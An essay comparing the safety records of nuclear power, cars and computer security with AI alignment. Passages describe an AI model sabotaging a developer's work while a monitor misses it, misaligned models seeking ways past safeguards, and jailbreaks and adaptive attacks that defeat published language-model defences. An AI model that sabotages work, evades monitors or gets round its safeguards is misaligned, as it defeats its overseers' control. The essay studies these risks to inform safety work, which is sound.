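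After 1979, American plant owners also set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share reports of problems, and operators got better training. Researchers went back to the subjects that WASH-1400 had handled poorly, such as earthquakes, fires and human error. A review of Wellock's book *Safe Enough?* describes a history full of mistakes, but one in which safety gradually improved, largely through better quantification.

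American reactors have since run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years without another meltdown. This is only weak evidence that the reforms worked, because even if the risk had stayed at one in 3,000 per reactor-year, there would be about a 22 per cent chance of no meltdown over that period.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

Perrow thought reforms could not remove the basic problem. He argued that some systems are so complex that small faults combine in ways nobody expects, and so tightly coupled that trouble spreads before anyone understands it. Extra safeguards add complexity. Operators need freedom to respond to surprises, but they also need central control because each part affects the others so quickly. He called accidents in such systems "normal", meaning that they are bound to happen eventually, even if rarely.

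Other researchers replied by studying organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They found that these organisations gave safety a high priority, worried constantly about failure and let the people closest to a problem act on it. *High reliability organizations* notes that this research rests on a few studies, and calls it an open question whether such practices consistently prevent accidents.

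*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticizes both Perrow and his opponents. Perrow's theory suggests that aircraft should have a high accident rate and manufacturing a low one, but airliners are very safe and many chemical plants are not. Perrow admitted that he might have judged how complex an industry was partly by how often it had accidents. His opponents, however, chose poor counterexamples, such as air traffic control, which is safe largely because its designers kept it loosely coupled, with enough space between planes for a controller to correct a mistake.

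Near misses do not settle the dispute either. Leveson and colleagues point out that a history of close calls with nuclear weapons could reflect luck or good safeguards. They think the risk depends on the design, and that removing a hazard usually works better than adding backups. Reactor designers can remove hazards only up to a point, because the fuel keeps producing heat for days after shutdown. Perrow's claim is hard to refute because he did not predict how often accidents would happen, but he was right that an accident can start with several faults that would each have been harmless alone.

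### Safety from building slowly

In the 1960s, American experts calculated for a future with 1,000 reactors in the United States. The country now has fewer than 100. At a rate of one meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, 1,000 reactors would have one about every three years. So accidents have been rare partly because there are few reactors, however safe engineers made each one.

Reactors also became extremely expensive. The two newest at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate. Some of the money spent on modern plants goes into stronger buildings and more backup systems, but some pays for delays and rework, so the total cost doesn't show how much safety was gained. Building slowly also leads to more deaths when coal supplies the electricity instead. A large reactor produces around 8 terawatt-hours a year, and by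 the figures above, producing that much electricity from coal would kill about 200 people.

The US government now wants regulators to move faster. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its rules and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. When its funding lapsed, the NRC stopped normal operations but continued essential work under the order.

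The order also calls for faster approval of designs that the Defense or Energy Department has already tested. This is a little like airliner makers waiting for air forces to try out new materials, but the air forces had decades of flights to learn from, which is far more experience than a few test reactors would provide.

### Analysis before an AI system is released

An AI developer could draw its own event tree, in which a model tries to sabotage the developer's work, a monitor misses the attempt, and nobody repairs the damage in time. The developer could then estimate the chance of each step and multiply the estimates, as reactor analysts do.

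Analysts can learn the failure rate of a given type of pump without having seen a meltdown, because such pumps behave in much the same way at different plants. It is harder to estimate how often a monitor will miss sabotage by an AI model, because that depends on the method of sabotage, and the next model may use a different one.

Even a careful calculation could have left something out. If p is the chance of disaster according to the analysis, w the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and q the chance of disaster if it does, then the overall chance is

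(1 − w) × p + w × q

Suppose an analysis puts the chance of disaster at one in a million. If there is a one per cent chance that it contains a serious mistake, and a one per cent chance of disaster in that case, the overall chance is about one in 10,000. Making the calculated figure smaller would hardly change the overall chance. A developer would do better to look for mistakes in the analysis or add a safeguard that still works if the analysis is wrong.

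In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky notes that Chernobyl's engineers had a written theory, based on known physics, of why the reactor should not explode. The theory failed when staff went from ordinary operation to a safety test. He expects the step from testable AI to superintelligence to be a far greater change. That is a strong reason to distrust a calculated probability for superintelligence. The reason is weaker for a system that resembles its predecessors and could not do irreversible damage.

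Analysis can still help developers find weak points, which is what WASH-1400 did best. An AI company could look for a single trick that defeats all its monitors, or a small fault that nobody would notice in time. It would learn more if its analysts were free to reach unwelcome conclusions, as Rasmussen's team did.

Somebody also has to act on what the analysts find. The chief designer of Chernobyl's reactor knew about the flaw in the control rods and told other plants that he would change the design, but he never did. An AI company is in a similar position to his if it writes its own safety argument, decides how much risk is acceptable and chooses whether to release the model.

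## Cars: whether makers adopt known safety measures unprompted

American car makers largely decided for themselves which safety measures to adopt until 1966, when Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for cars. Their record shows which measures they adopted by choice and how much more they did when the law required it.

### A century of road deaths

The table's figures up to 2024 come from the FHWA, the federal highway agency, and those for 2025 come from NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026).

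| Year | Road deaths, US | Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1921 | 13,253 | 24.08 |
| 1937 | 37,819 | 14.00 |
| 1950 | 33,186 | 7.24 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 4.41 |
| 1992 | 39,250 | 1.75 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2025 | 36,640 | 1.10 |

Between 1921 and 1966, US road deaths per mile driven fell by 77 per cent, but the number of deaths nearly quadrupled because Americans were driving about 17 times as far. Both figures then fell a long way, before the number of deaths rose by almost a third from 2014 to 2021. Deaths have since fallen again, and NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 16,750 in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles.

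The road death rate fell by about 3.2 per cent a year from 1921 to 1966 and about 2.7 per cent a year from 1966 to 2025, so federal regulation did not speed up the decline. But regulation may have kept the decline going after the easier improvements had run out, since the rate had risen from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 in 1966.

### Sixty years of seat belts

Pilots wore seat belts before the First World War, decades before car makers offered them. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a study for NHTSA, dates the first factory-fitted lap belts to 1956, when they were an optional extra on some cars. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed the modern belt that crosses both the lap and the chest, and Volvo let other makers copy it for free.

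Ford advertised seat belts and padded dashboards in 1956, and Chevrolet outsold it that year. Many people in the industry concluded that safety didn't sell. One year's sales were weak evidence for that, but the conclusion gave makers a reason to keep seat belts optional.

The federal government required belts in new cars from 1968, but most people did not wear them. For the 1974 models, regulators tried requiring a device that stopped the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it so much that Congress banned the requirement within about a year. In 1984 only about one driver in seven wore a belt.

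That year New York became the first state to require people to wear belts, and most other states followed. Car makers campaigned for these laws, partly because the government had offered to drop a planned requirement for air bags or automatic belts if enough states passed such laws. According to Kahane, the risk of dying in an average vehicle fell abruptly only once between 1960 and 2012. The drop came between 1984 and 1988, when millions of people started using belts that had been in their cars for years.

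The engineering was ready in 1959, but the mandate to fit belts came in 1968, 12 years after the first factory-fitted belts. The first law on wearing them came in 1984. Belt use was 86 per cent in 2012 and, according to NHTSA's *Occupant Protection*, 90.3 per cent in 2020. NHTSA's *Traffic Crashes Cost America $340 Billion in 2019* estimates that belts saved 404,000 lives from 1975 to 2019.

Makers were responsible for only part of this delay. Their customers did not much want belts and often refused to wear them, which counts against Decker's argument that customers will pay companies to make AI safe. Even a very good safety measure can be hard to sell, because a driver who never crashes gets nothing from a belt except mild discomfort.

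### What changed in 1966

In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, the lawyer Ralph Nader argued that carmakers knew how to protect people in crashes but preferred to spend money on styling and blame drivers. For example, a rigid steering column could impale a driver in a crash he might otherwise have survived. In the first chapter, Nader attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, whose rear suspension he thought could make the car uncontrollable. A 1972 federal study found that the Corvair handled about as well as similar cars, so his most famous example was weaker than his general argument.

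General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act became law that September. It let the government set minimum standards for all new vehicles and made companies tell owners about safety defects. From 1974, companies also had to repair the defects for free.

Recalls gave cars something like aviation's system for correcting faults, but it depends on makers disclosing the faults they know about. By 2005, engineers at General Motors knew that the ignition switch in some small cars could slip out of position while driving, which could disable the air bags. The company did not recall the cars until 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

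### How many lives the technology saved

NHTSA measures the effect of a safety technology by comparing crashes involving vehicles built just before and just after it was introduced. Kahane combined the results of many such studies. Suppose 1,000 drivers without belts die in frontal collisions in cars built to the standards of 1960. A steering column that collapses on impact reduces such deaths by 12.1 per cent, so 879 would still die. Lap and shoulder belts would reduce the remaining deaths by 42 per cent, to 510, and air bags would then reduce those by 25.3 per cent, to 381.

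Kahane's model starts from recorded deaths. For every 381 belted drivers who die in such crashes in cars with all three technologies, it estimates that the technologies saved 619 others. In total, it estimates that 613,501 lives were saved from 1960 to 2012, with the annual number rising from 115 to 27,621. NHTSA's newer *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that more than 860,000 lives were saved from 1968 to 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019, when 36,355 people died on the roads.

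In its announcement, NHTSA credits federal standards with saving all these lives, which is too generous. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) separate equipment that makers added voluntarily from equipment they added because of the standards. They attribute 37 per cent of the monetary value of the deaths, injuries and damage avoided to voluntary equipment and 63 per cent to the standards.

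They look at what share of new vehicles already had a technology when NHTSA first proposed requiring it. If 30 per cent had it then and all had it two years later, they count 30 per cent as voluntary and 70 per cent as the result of the rule. This could understate voluntary adoption, because some makers would have kept adding the technology anyway. It could also overstate voluntary adoption, because some makers may have acted early when they saw a rule coming, and some early equipment may not have met the final standard.

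The safety equipment that makers adopted voluntarily produced about $14 of benefit for each dollar it cost, while the equipment attributed to government standards produced about $19. Makers had therefore not simply adopted the best measures and left the poor ones to the government. The benefits went mostly to people who avoided death or injury, so a measure could be excellent value for the public without being profitable for the company.

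New safety technologies still spread slowly. In Automotive Fleet, William Wallace of Consumer Reports complains that makers often charge extra for lifesaving features, so these take decades to become standard. His organisation estimates that automatic emergency braking, lane departure warnings and blind spot warnings would together prevent about 11,000 deaths a year if every vehicle had them.

### Roads, medicine, drink and experience

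Safer vehicles are only part of the reason for the falling death rate. For people in cars and light trucks, deaths per mile fell by 81 per cent from 1960 to 2012. Kahane divides this into two factors, the risk due to the vehicle and the risk due to everything else:

0.44 × 0.43 = 0.19

The vehicle risk fell to 44 per cent of its 1960 level, the other risks to 43 per cent, and the overall rate to 19 per cent.

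The timing was very different, though. In 1975 the vehicle risk was still above 90 per cent of its old level, because many cars on the road were older than the federal standards. Yet the national death rate had already fallen by more than a third since 1966. Kahane attributes the early improvement mainly to baby boomers growing out of their dangerous teenage years, the opening of new interstate highways, more women driving, and lower speed limits prompted by an energy crisis.

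By 1983 the vehicle risk had fallen only to 87 per cent of its 1960 level, while the other risks had fallen to 51 per cent. By 2012 the vehicle risk had roughly halved again, to 44 per cent, while the other risks had fallen only to 43 per cent. The 1966 act therefore explains little of the decline in its first decade, but safer vehicles and belt laws explain most of the later decline.

Drink-driving laws and campaigns probably helped too. Alcohol-impaired driving accounted for more than 40 per cent of road deaths in 1984 and 31 per cent in 2012. If the number of other deaths had stayed the same, that drop would have cut total deaths by about 13 per cent. Kahane's figures do not isolate the effects of better roads and emergency medicine. Those effects may have been larger than they look, because growing numbers of older drivers and a shift to outer suburbs with faster roads would have tended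 to raise deaths.

Experience with cars may explain some of the decline before 1966. In 1949 the British statistician R. J. Smeed compared 20 countries and found that those with more vehicles per person had fewer deaths per vehicle. People seem to become safer around cars as cars become common, although richer countries, which tend to have more cars, also have better roads and hospitals.

### Do drivers cancel out the gains?

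NHTSA's estimates assume that people would have driven just as carefully in less safe cars. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued instead that drivers who feel better protected take more risks, such as driving faster. Engineering studies implied that there would have been about 20 per cent more deaths without the new standards. Peltzman projected earlier trends forward and found that the standards had not reduced total deaths. There was some sign that fewer people were dying inside cars but more pedestrians were being killed.

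Peltzman's data ended in 1972, when many cars still lacked the new equipment. Kahane estimated that vehicles had become less than 10 per cent safer by 1975, so Peltzman could have found little effect on deaths even if drivers had not changed their behaviour.

Later figures provide a better test. After 1983, the vehicle risk halved and the risk from everything else fell, whereas the latter would have doubled if drivers had fully cancelled out the improvements. The figures do not rule out a smaller effect, because drink-driving laws were also reducing the risk from everything else, and pedestrians are not included.

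In a 2003 study of belt laws across American states, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though it saved fewer lives than NHTSA had assumed. They found no significant sign that it made people drive more carelessly. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit found in 2007 that NASCAR drivers did take more risks as their cars became safer, but injuries still went down. Peltzman was probably right that some people respond to safety equipment by taking more risks, but wrong that this cancels out the benefit.

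### How much further the rate could have fallen

Japan reduced its road deaths far more than the United States did. Japanese police recorded 16,765 deaths in 1970 and 2,636 in 2021, a fall of 84 per cent, while American deaths fell by 20 per cent. By 2007, Japan's death rate per kilometre had fallen to about a sixth of its 1970 level. If the American rate had fallen as far, about 16,500 fewer people would have died on American roads that year.

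The difference can't be due mainly to a lack of technology, since Japanese companies were selling cars in both countries. Japan also improved street lighting and built separate paths for pedestrians. In the United States, deaths of pedestrians and cyclists have recently reached their highest level in 30 years. Several other countries require new cars to have features that protect pedestrians in a crash, but the United States has been slower to act. Some of the gap may be due to Japan's smaller cars and excellent railways rather than its safety policy.

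### Cars without drivers

Crawford, the historian of technology, cites self-driving cars as an example of companies taking more care in advance than they used to. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by June 2026. It reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or about three where human drivers would have had 58.

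Federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, whoever was at fault. The company compares them with police records of human crashes, leaving out freeways and adjusting for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adjusts for the roughly one in three injury crashes that people never report to the police. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a journal article covering 56.7 million miles, uses much the same method.

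Waymo made the comparison itself, and its adjustment for unreported crashes uses a national average that may not fit each city. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober person in a new car would be harder to beat. But the reduction is large enough that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

Much less is known about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Under the 3/n rule from aircraft testing, even driving that distance without a death would show only that the death rate was probably below 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is about the national average.

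No law required Waymo to be so much safer than human drivers. But a driverless taxi company has a stronger reason to prevent crashes than an ordinary car maker, because it cannot blame the driver. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the following year. Companies may do more for safety unprompted when one visible failure could ruin them, though in Cruise's case a regulator had to suspend the permits.

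### How much AI companies spend on safety

If AI follows the history of the seat belt, researchers could solve part of the alignment problem, but companies might not use the solution, or their customers might switch it off. A monitor that checks each action of an AI agent might be as unpopular as the device that stopped cars from starting until seat belts were fastened. Better safeguards might also tempt companies to give AI more dangerous work, much as Peltzman thought safer cars would tempt drivers to speed.

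Spending is one rough sign of how seriously companies take safety. Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, writes that AI capabilities get more than 100 times as much investment as safety. He gives no source for the figure, and in the comments he admits he spent minimal time justifying the post's claims. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* puts the ratio for alignment at 1,000 to one. Because the two estimates differ by a factor of ten, they show little more than that capabilities get the larger share.

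Dickens also compares the care taken in AI with the care taken in the Apollo programme. He describes Apollo engineers who worked out minute details, ran repeated simulations and planned for remote possibilities, and he sees nothing similar in AI. He also points to cryptography, where experts usually spend two to five years trying to break a new algorithm before anyone relies on it. AI companies could adopt a similar practice without a scientific breakthrough.

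Other measures of effort are also indirect. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) uses a rough staffing estimate to suggest that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* uses an AI model to classify the companies' publications from their titles. Its results for Google DeepMind are hard to compare with those for OpenAI and Anthropic, because an indexed research paper differs from a post on a company's front page. Neither method measures the computing power used for safety, which could be a large part of the cost.

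It is also unclear what should count as safety spending, since a company could call the same training safety work or product development. Even an accurate ratio would not show whether spending was sufficient. Simons and colleagues estimate that the average new car in 2019 had $2,428 of safety equipment beyond what was standard in 1965. That was probably less than a tenth of the car's price, but the equipment saved many lives because engineers already knew what worked. Alignment researchers are still looking for methods that will work on much stronger systems, so they may need a larger share of spending.

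AI companies have a better record than the early car makers in one respect, because they began safety research long before any law required it. In 2016, researchers from Google and OpenAI helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described ways a system could pursue the wrong objective. A year later, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published a method of training AI on human judgements, and companies later used this method on their chatbots.

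But car makers had also supported safety research before they had to. Ford and Chrysler helped pay for studies of crash injuries at Cornell University in the 1950s, about a decade before federal law required them to act on such findings. Paying for research is much easier than delaying a product or adding something customers don't want.

Companies can also abandon voluntary measures. Dickens points out that in 2026 Anthropic removed its commitments to pause development under certain conditions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports on an index of nine companies compiled by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action against AI risk. The institute credits the companies with useful work, such as research on the inner workings of models, but judges their measures inadequate to keep a sufficiently capable system under control.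 The industry's weakest category was preventing disasters from such a loss of control.

Many people died because of delays in making cars safer, but those delays never threatened everyone at once. Almost 1.5 million Americans had died on the roads by the end of 1965, a few in each crash, and Congress could still pass a law the next year that protected later drivers. Those deaths also gave campaigners plenty of evidence that something was wrong. If an AI system caused an irrecoverable failure, there might be far less warning, and it would be too late to pass a law afterwards.

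## Computer security: what happens when someone is looking for the flaws

Hackers change their methods in response to defences, whereas car crashes do not change in response to seat belts, so a seat belt works as well now as it did in 1959. In *Stop comparing safety and cybersecurity, they have very little in common*, Ross Haleliuk, who writes about the security industry, gives this as his main reason for rejecting seat belts as a model for cybersecurity. He recalls the entrepreneur Dug Song remarking that a plane crashes the same way only once or maybe twice, while hackers break into organisations the same way over and over.

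Alignment could turn out like either field. People already search for ways around the safeguards on AI models, and a misaligned model might do so too. The risk of failures that someone is trying to cause has to be calculated differently from the risk of failures that happen by chance.

### Why one remaining flaw can be enough

Suppose a program has 100 faults, and each makes it fail in one run out of a million. Ordinary users see a failure about once in 10,000 runs. If programmers fix 99 of the faults, the failure rate for these users falls by 99 per cent, to one in a million runs. But an attacker who knows about the remaining fault can make the program fail every time.

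Fixing faults slows down an attacker, who has to find one that remains. Suppose there are 10,000 places where a fault could be, and the attacker checks them in random order. With 100 faults, finding one takes about 99 checks on average. With only one fault left, it takes about 5,000, roughly fifty times as many. At one check per second, that is still less than an hour and a half, and the attacker can then use the fault against everyone who runs the program.

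Engineers can often count on random errors to cancel out. If a machine adds up 10,000 readings, and each is wrong by one unit in a random direction, the total will typically be off by about 100, the square root of 10,000. If an opponent makes all the errors go in the same direction, the total will be off by 10,000.

Yudkowsky drew this distinction in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue about software published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He wrote that keeping a system out of strange states is much harder when something is selecting for those states than when they arise only by accident. Selection can also reach states that the designers never imagined.

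### More than 100,000 new flaws in a year

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use. Software companies and security researchers list the ones they make public in a shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The yearly totals here are sums of the monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*.

| Period | New CVE entries |
| --- | --- |
| 2020 | 14,287 |
| 2022 | 24,647 |
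| 2024 | 39,718 |
| 2025 | 47,801 |
| January–November 2026 | 106,057 |

The number of entries has grown more than forecasters expected. In February 2026 FIRST, an association of security response teams, predicted about 59,000 entries for the year, with a 90 per cent chance of a total between 30,012 and 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). If December matches November, the total will be about 123,000.

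These figures count flaws that people found and listed, so they can rise even if software is not getting worse. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, attributed most of the unexpected growth up to April to cataloguing. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, added 4,313 entries in four months, compared with 785 in the same months of 2025. Many of the 4,313 were for flaws it had already listed elsewhere. Gamblin estimated that less than 1 per cent of the new entries from GitHub and another fast-growing contributor needed urgent attention.

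Cataloguing is a less convincing explanation for the increase that followed. Gamblin projected about 5,600 entries for November, but there were 17,223. The share rated high or critical in severity also rose, from 41 per cent in 2025 to 50 per cent in 2026, so the new entries were not mostly trivial.

AI is probably a large part of the reason. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find vulnerabilities on its own, and gave trusted partners access so they could fix their software. According to Epoch AI, the model had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity bugs by 22 May. Gamblin reports that Anthropic's models found 22 of the flaws Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148, and that a newer model found 271 old flaws that were fixed in Firefox 150.

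Each repaired flaw is one fewer for attackers to use, so the record count could be a sign that software is becoming safer. But Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) acknowledges that AI now finds bugs faster than people can check and fix them. If an AI can find a flaw for the software's maker, a similar AI can find it for an attacker. The benefit therefore depends on who gets the AI first and how quickly people install the repairs.

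### An old and well-understood mistake

Many serious vulnerabilities come from mistakes that programmers have understood for decades. A program might set aside memory for 100 numbers and then write a 101st. Some programming languages, such as C and C++, do not check for this, so the extra number overwrites whatever the computer has stored next to the first 100. Attackers can sometimes use such memory errors to take control of the machine. The Morris worm, which disabled thousands of computers in 1988, spread partly through one such error.

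*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) puts memory errors at about 70 per cent of all reported vulnerabilities. The figure comes from companies such as Microsoft that write much of their code in C and C++, so it is too high for software in general. It is still a remarkable share for those companies. Researchers spent decades inventing protections for programs in these languages, and attackers found ways past each one.

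More careful engineering reduces bugs, but it is expensive. According to Williams-King and colleagues, professional software typically has 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines of code. NASA spent about $30 million a year on one 400,000-line program to reduce that rate to 0.01, or about four bugs in the whole program instead of at least 6,000. Few companies would pay $75 a year for each line of code, and NASA has still lost missions to software errors.

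### Who pays for a flaw

Security also stays poor because the people who could fix a flaw often do not bear the losses it causes. In 2001 Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, illustrated this with cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain the customer had to prove the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. British banks grew careless and suffered a wave of fraud, while American banks suffered less even though they spent less on security.

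Sometimes the victims of a security flaw have no dealings with the product's maker. In 2016 hackers took over hundreds of thousands of cheap internet-connected devices, such as cameras, and used them to knock major websites offline. The cameras still worked, so owners had little reason to complain and manufacturers little reason to improve them.

Buyers who care about security have trouble paying for it because they can't tell which of two programs is more secure. A company that spends a year removing flaws may lose customers to a rival whose product looks the same and came out sooner. AI has the same problem, since a buyer can't easily tell a well-aligned model from one that merely does well on tests.

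Companies can also fail to install fixes that already exist. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit-reporting company, through a flaw that had had a fix available for two months. Most of those people had never chosen to deal with Equifax. The company later agreed to pay at least $575 million, or about $4 per person. Haleliuk writes that most businesses treat such break-ins as a cost of doing business.

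The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is meant to change these incentives by making manufacturers of connected products responsible for handling vulnerabilities. Most of its requirements were due to take effect in December 2027, almost forty years after the Morris worm.

### How Android removed most of its memory errors

Google has had much more success with Android, its phone operating system, by having programmers write new parts of it in a language called Rust. Rust's compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, rejects most code that could make a memory error. Programmers can switch off some of the checks where they have to, but they must mark that code as unsafe. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code is marked this way.

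The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that their share of Android's vulnerabilities fell from over 70 per cent in the first years of that period to less than 20 per cent in 2025. Google achieved this by leaving most of the old code in place and concentrating on new code, where programmers introduce new flaws.

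By late 2025 Android contained about five million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. One flaw is a small sample, but the true rate of such discoveries is probably below one per million lines, which would still be about a thousand times lower than the rate for C and C++. The comparison somewhat overstates Rust's advantage, because people have had many more years to find flaws in the older code, but the Rust code would need to contain thousands of undiscovered flaws to close the gap.

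A simple model shows why this worked better than patching. Suppose a program has N flaws. An attacker finds each one with probability a, and the defenders have already fixed each one with probability d. If all these chances are independent, the probability that the attacker finds at least one usable flaw is

1 − (1 − a(1 − d))ᴺ

If a program has 200 flaws, an attacker finds half of them and defenders fix 90 per cent in time, the attacker is almost certain to get in. At the same rates, the attacker's chance of getting into a program with only two flaws is about 10 per cent. To lower the risk that far for the program with 200 flaws, the defenders would have to fix about 99.9 per cent of them in time.

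Rust also saved work. Vander Stoep reports that changes written in Rust spent about 25 per cent less time in review than changes in C++, and that engineers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Most earlier protections had made software slower or delayed its release. A safety measure that speeds up development doesn't need a law or a manager willing to accept delays, so an alignment method that also sped up development would spread much more easily.

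Android's engineers kept their other defences alongside Rust. The one flaw they found in the Rust code never reached a public release, and a separate protection in the phone's memory system would have made it useless to attackers. That protection also turned silent damage into a visible crash, which helped the engineers find the flaw.

Rust doesn't stop attackers from using stolen passwords or exploiting a program that gives the wrong person access. Haleliuk is right that when thousands of companies use the same product, one flaw can expose them all. But he overstates the case when he writes that standardisation cannot solve security problems, because a standard language can protect everyone who uses it if it removes the cause of a mistake.

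### Encryption that has lasted

Encryption is the other great success. Since 2001 the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) has protected data such as bank payments and private messages. It scrambles the data with a secret key. Each extra binary digit in the key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try but adds very little work for the user. A 128-digit binary key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all.

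A cipher can still have a mathematical weakness that makes guessing the key unnecessary. Cryptographers look for such weaknesses in AES by attacking simplified versions that scramble the data in fewer rounds. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had sped up the best attack on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack would still need about 2¹⁰⁵ messages encrypted with the victim's key. Collecting them at a billion billion messages a second would take more than a million years.

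AES has withstood 25 years of attack by people and now some by AI. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green thinks ciphers of this type are robust because they are so messy and hard to untangle. He is less confident about public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret. It depends on a handful of mathematical problems that seem hard, and he says too few people have studied them to rule out better attacks.

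Software that uses a strong cipher can still be insecure. Mythos Preview had earlier found errors in several widely used encryption programs, where programmers had implemented sound mathematics incorrectly.

### The fall of HAWK

HAWK was a new digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers hoped it would withstand future quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes now in use. NIST, the US standards institute, had advanced it to the third round of evaluation for a standard. According to *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), NIST liked its performance and encouraged further analysis of its security.

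HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Mythos Preview and one Anthropic researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, found a much better attack. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, proved that an attacker could recover a key by solving problems of about half the expected size.

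The number of steps an attack needs grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so halving the size greatly reduces that number. For a small version of HAWK that its designers had published as a challenge, the expected number of steps fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The versions meant for real use remained impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security but reduce HAWK's efficiency, its main attraction, so its designers withdrew it on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the attack.

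People who trust in gradual improvement can reasonably count this as a success. NIST holds a public competition so that people can attack a scheme before anyone depends on it, and nobody had deployed HAWK. Researchers had already broken other candidates, including SIKE, which took an hour on a laptop. Green thinks the timing is fortunate, because the world is replacing its public-key systems now and can still drop the weak candidates.

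The designers also found the attack less shocking than the headlines implied. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that his team had gone "one step too far" in pursuit of efficiency. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week, but Anthropic had shared its attack with the designers in June, so the AI was at least several weeks ahead.

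HAWK is more worrying as evidence about testing. Two years without a successful attack showed that the scheme could resist the people who had tried, with the time and tools they had. Green writes that the new attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. If AI safeguards survive attacks by today's researchers and models, that may be equally weak evidence that they would survive attacks by stronger ones.

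Checking a result can take longer than finding it. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it and seeing whether it recovers the key. The AES attack is too large to run. Mythos Preview found it in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Many claims about alignment are harder to check than either attack, because researchers have no agreed test for whether a model's aims are sound.

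### Hostile inputs to AI models

Machine-learning models have their own security problem, which has proved hard to fix, much as memory errors did. In 2013 researchers found that they could make an image classifier, a model that labels pictures, mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Random changes of the same size rarely affect the label. The chosen changes work because their effects add up instead of cancelling out, like the errors in the 10,000 readings when they all point the same way.

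Researchers then proposed defences, but new attacks soon broke each one. Williams-King and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that after some 9,000 papers, nobody had found a satisfactory lasting defence. They cite Nicholas Carlini, who broke many of the proposed defences. He thinks researchers may have made the problem too hard by giving attackers full access to the model, but also that language models may be even harder to protect.

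Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and users look for wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get around the refusals. One widely known jailbreak worked on OpenAI's models for 22 months, until July 2024. Williams-King and colleagues blame the design of language models, which receive the developer's instructions and the user's text as one stream of words, with no firm boundary between what to obey and what only to read. Memory errors similarly let an outsider's data interfere with a program's own instructions.

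Newer results are similar. In October 2025 Carlini, Milad Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences for language models with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested against attacks that were not adapted to the defence.

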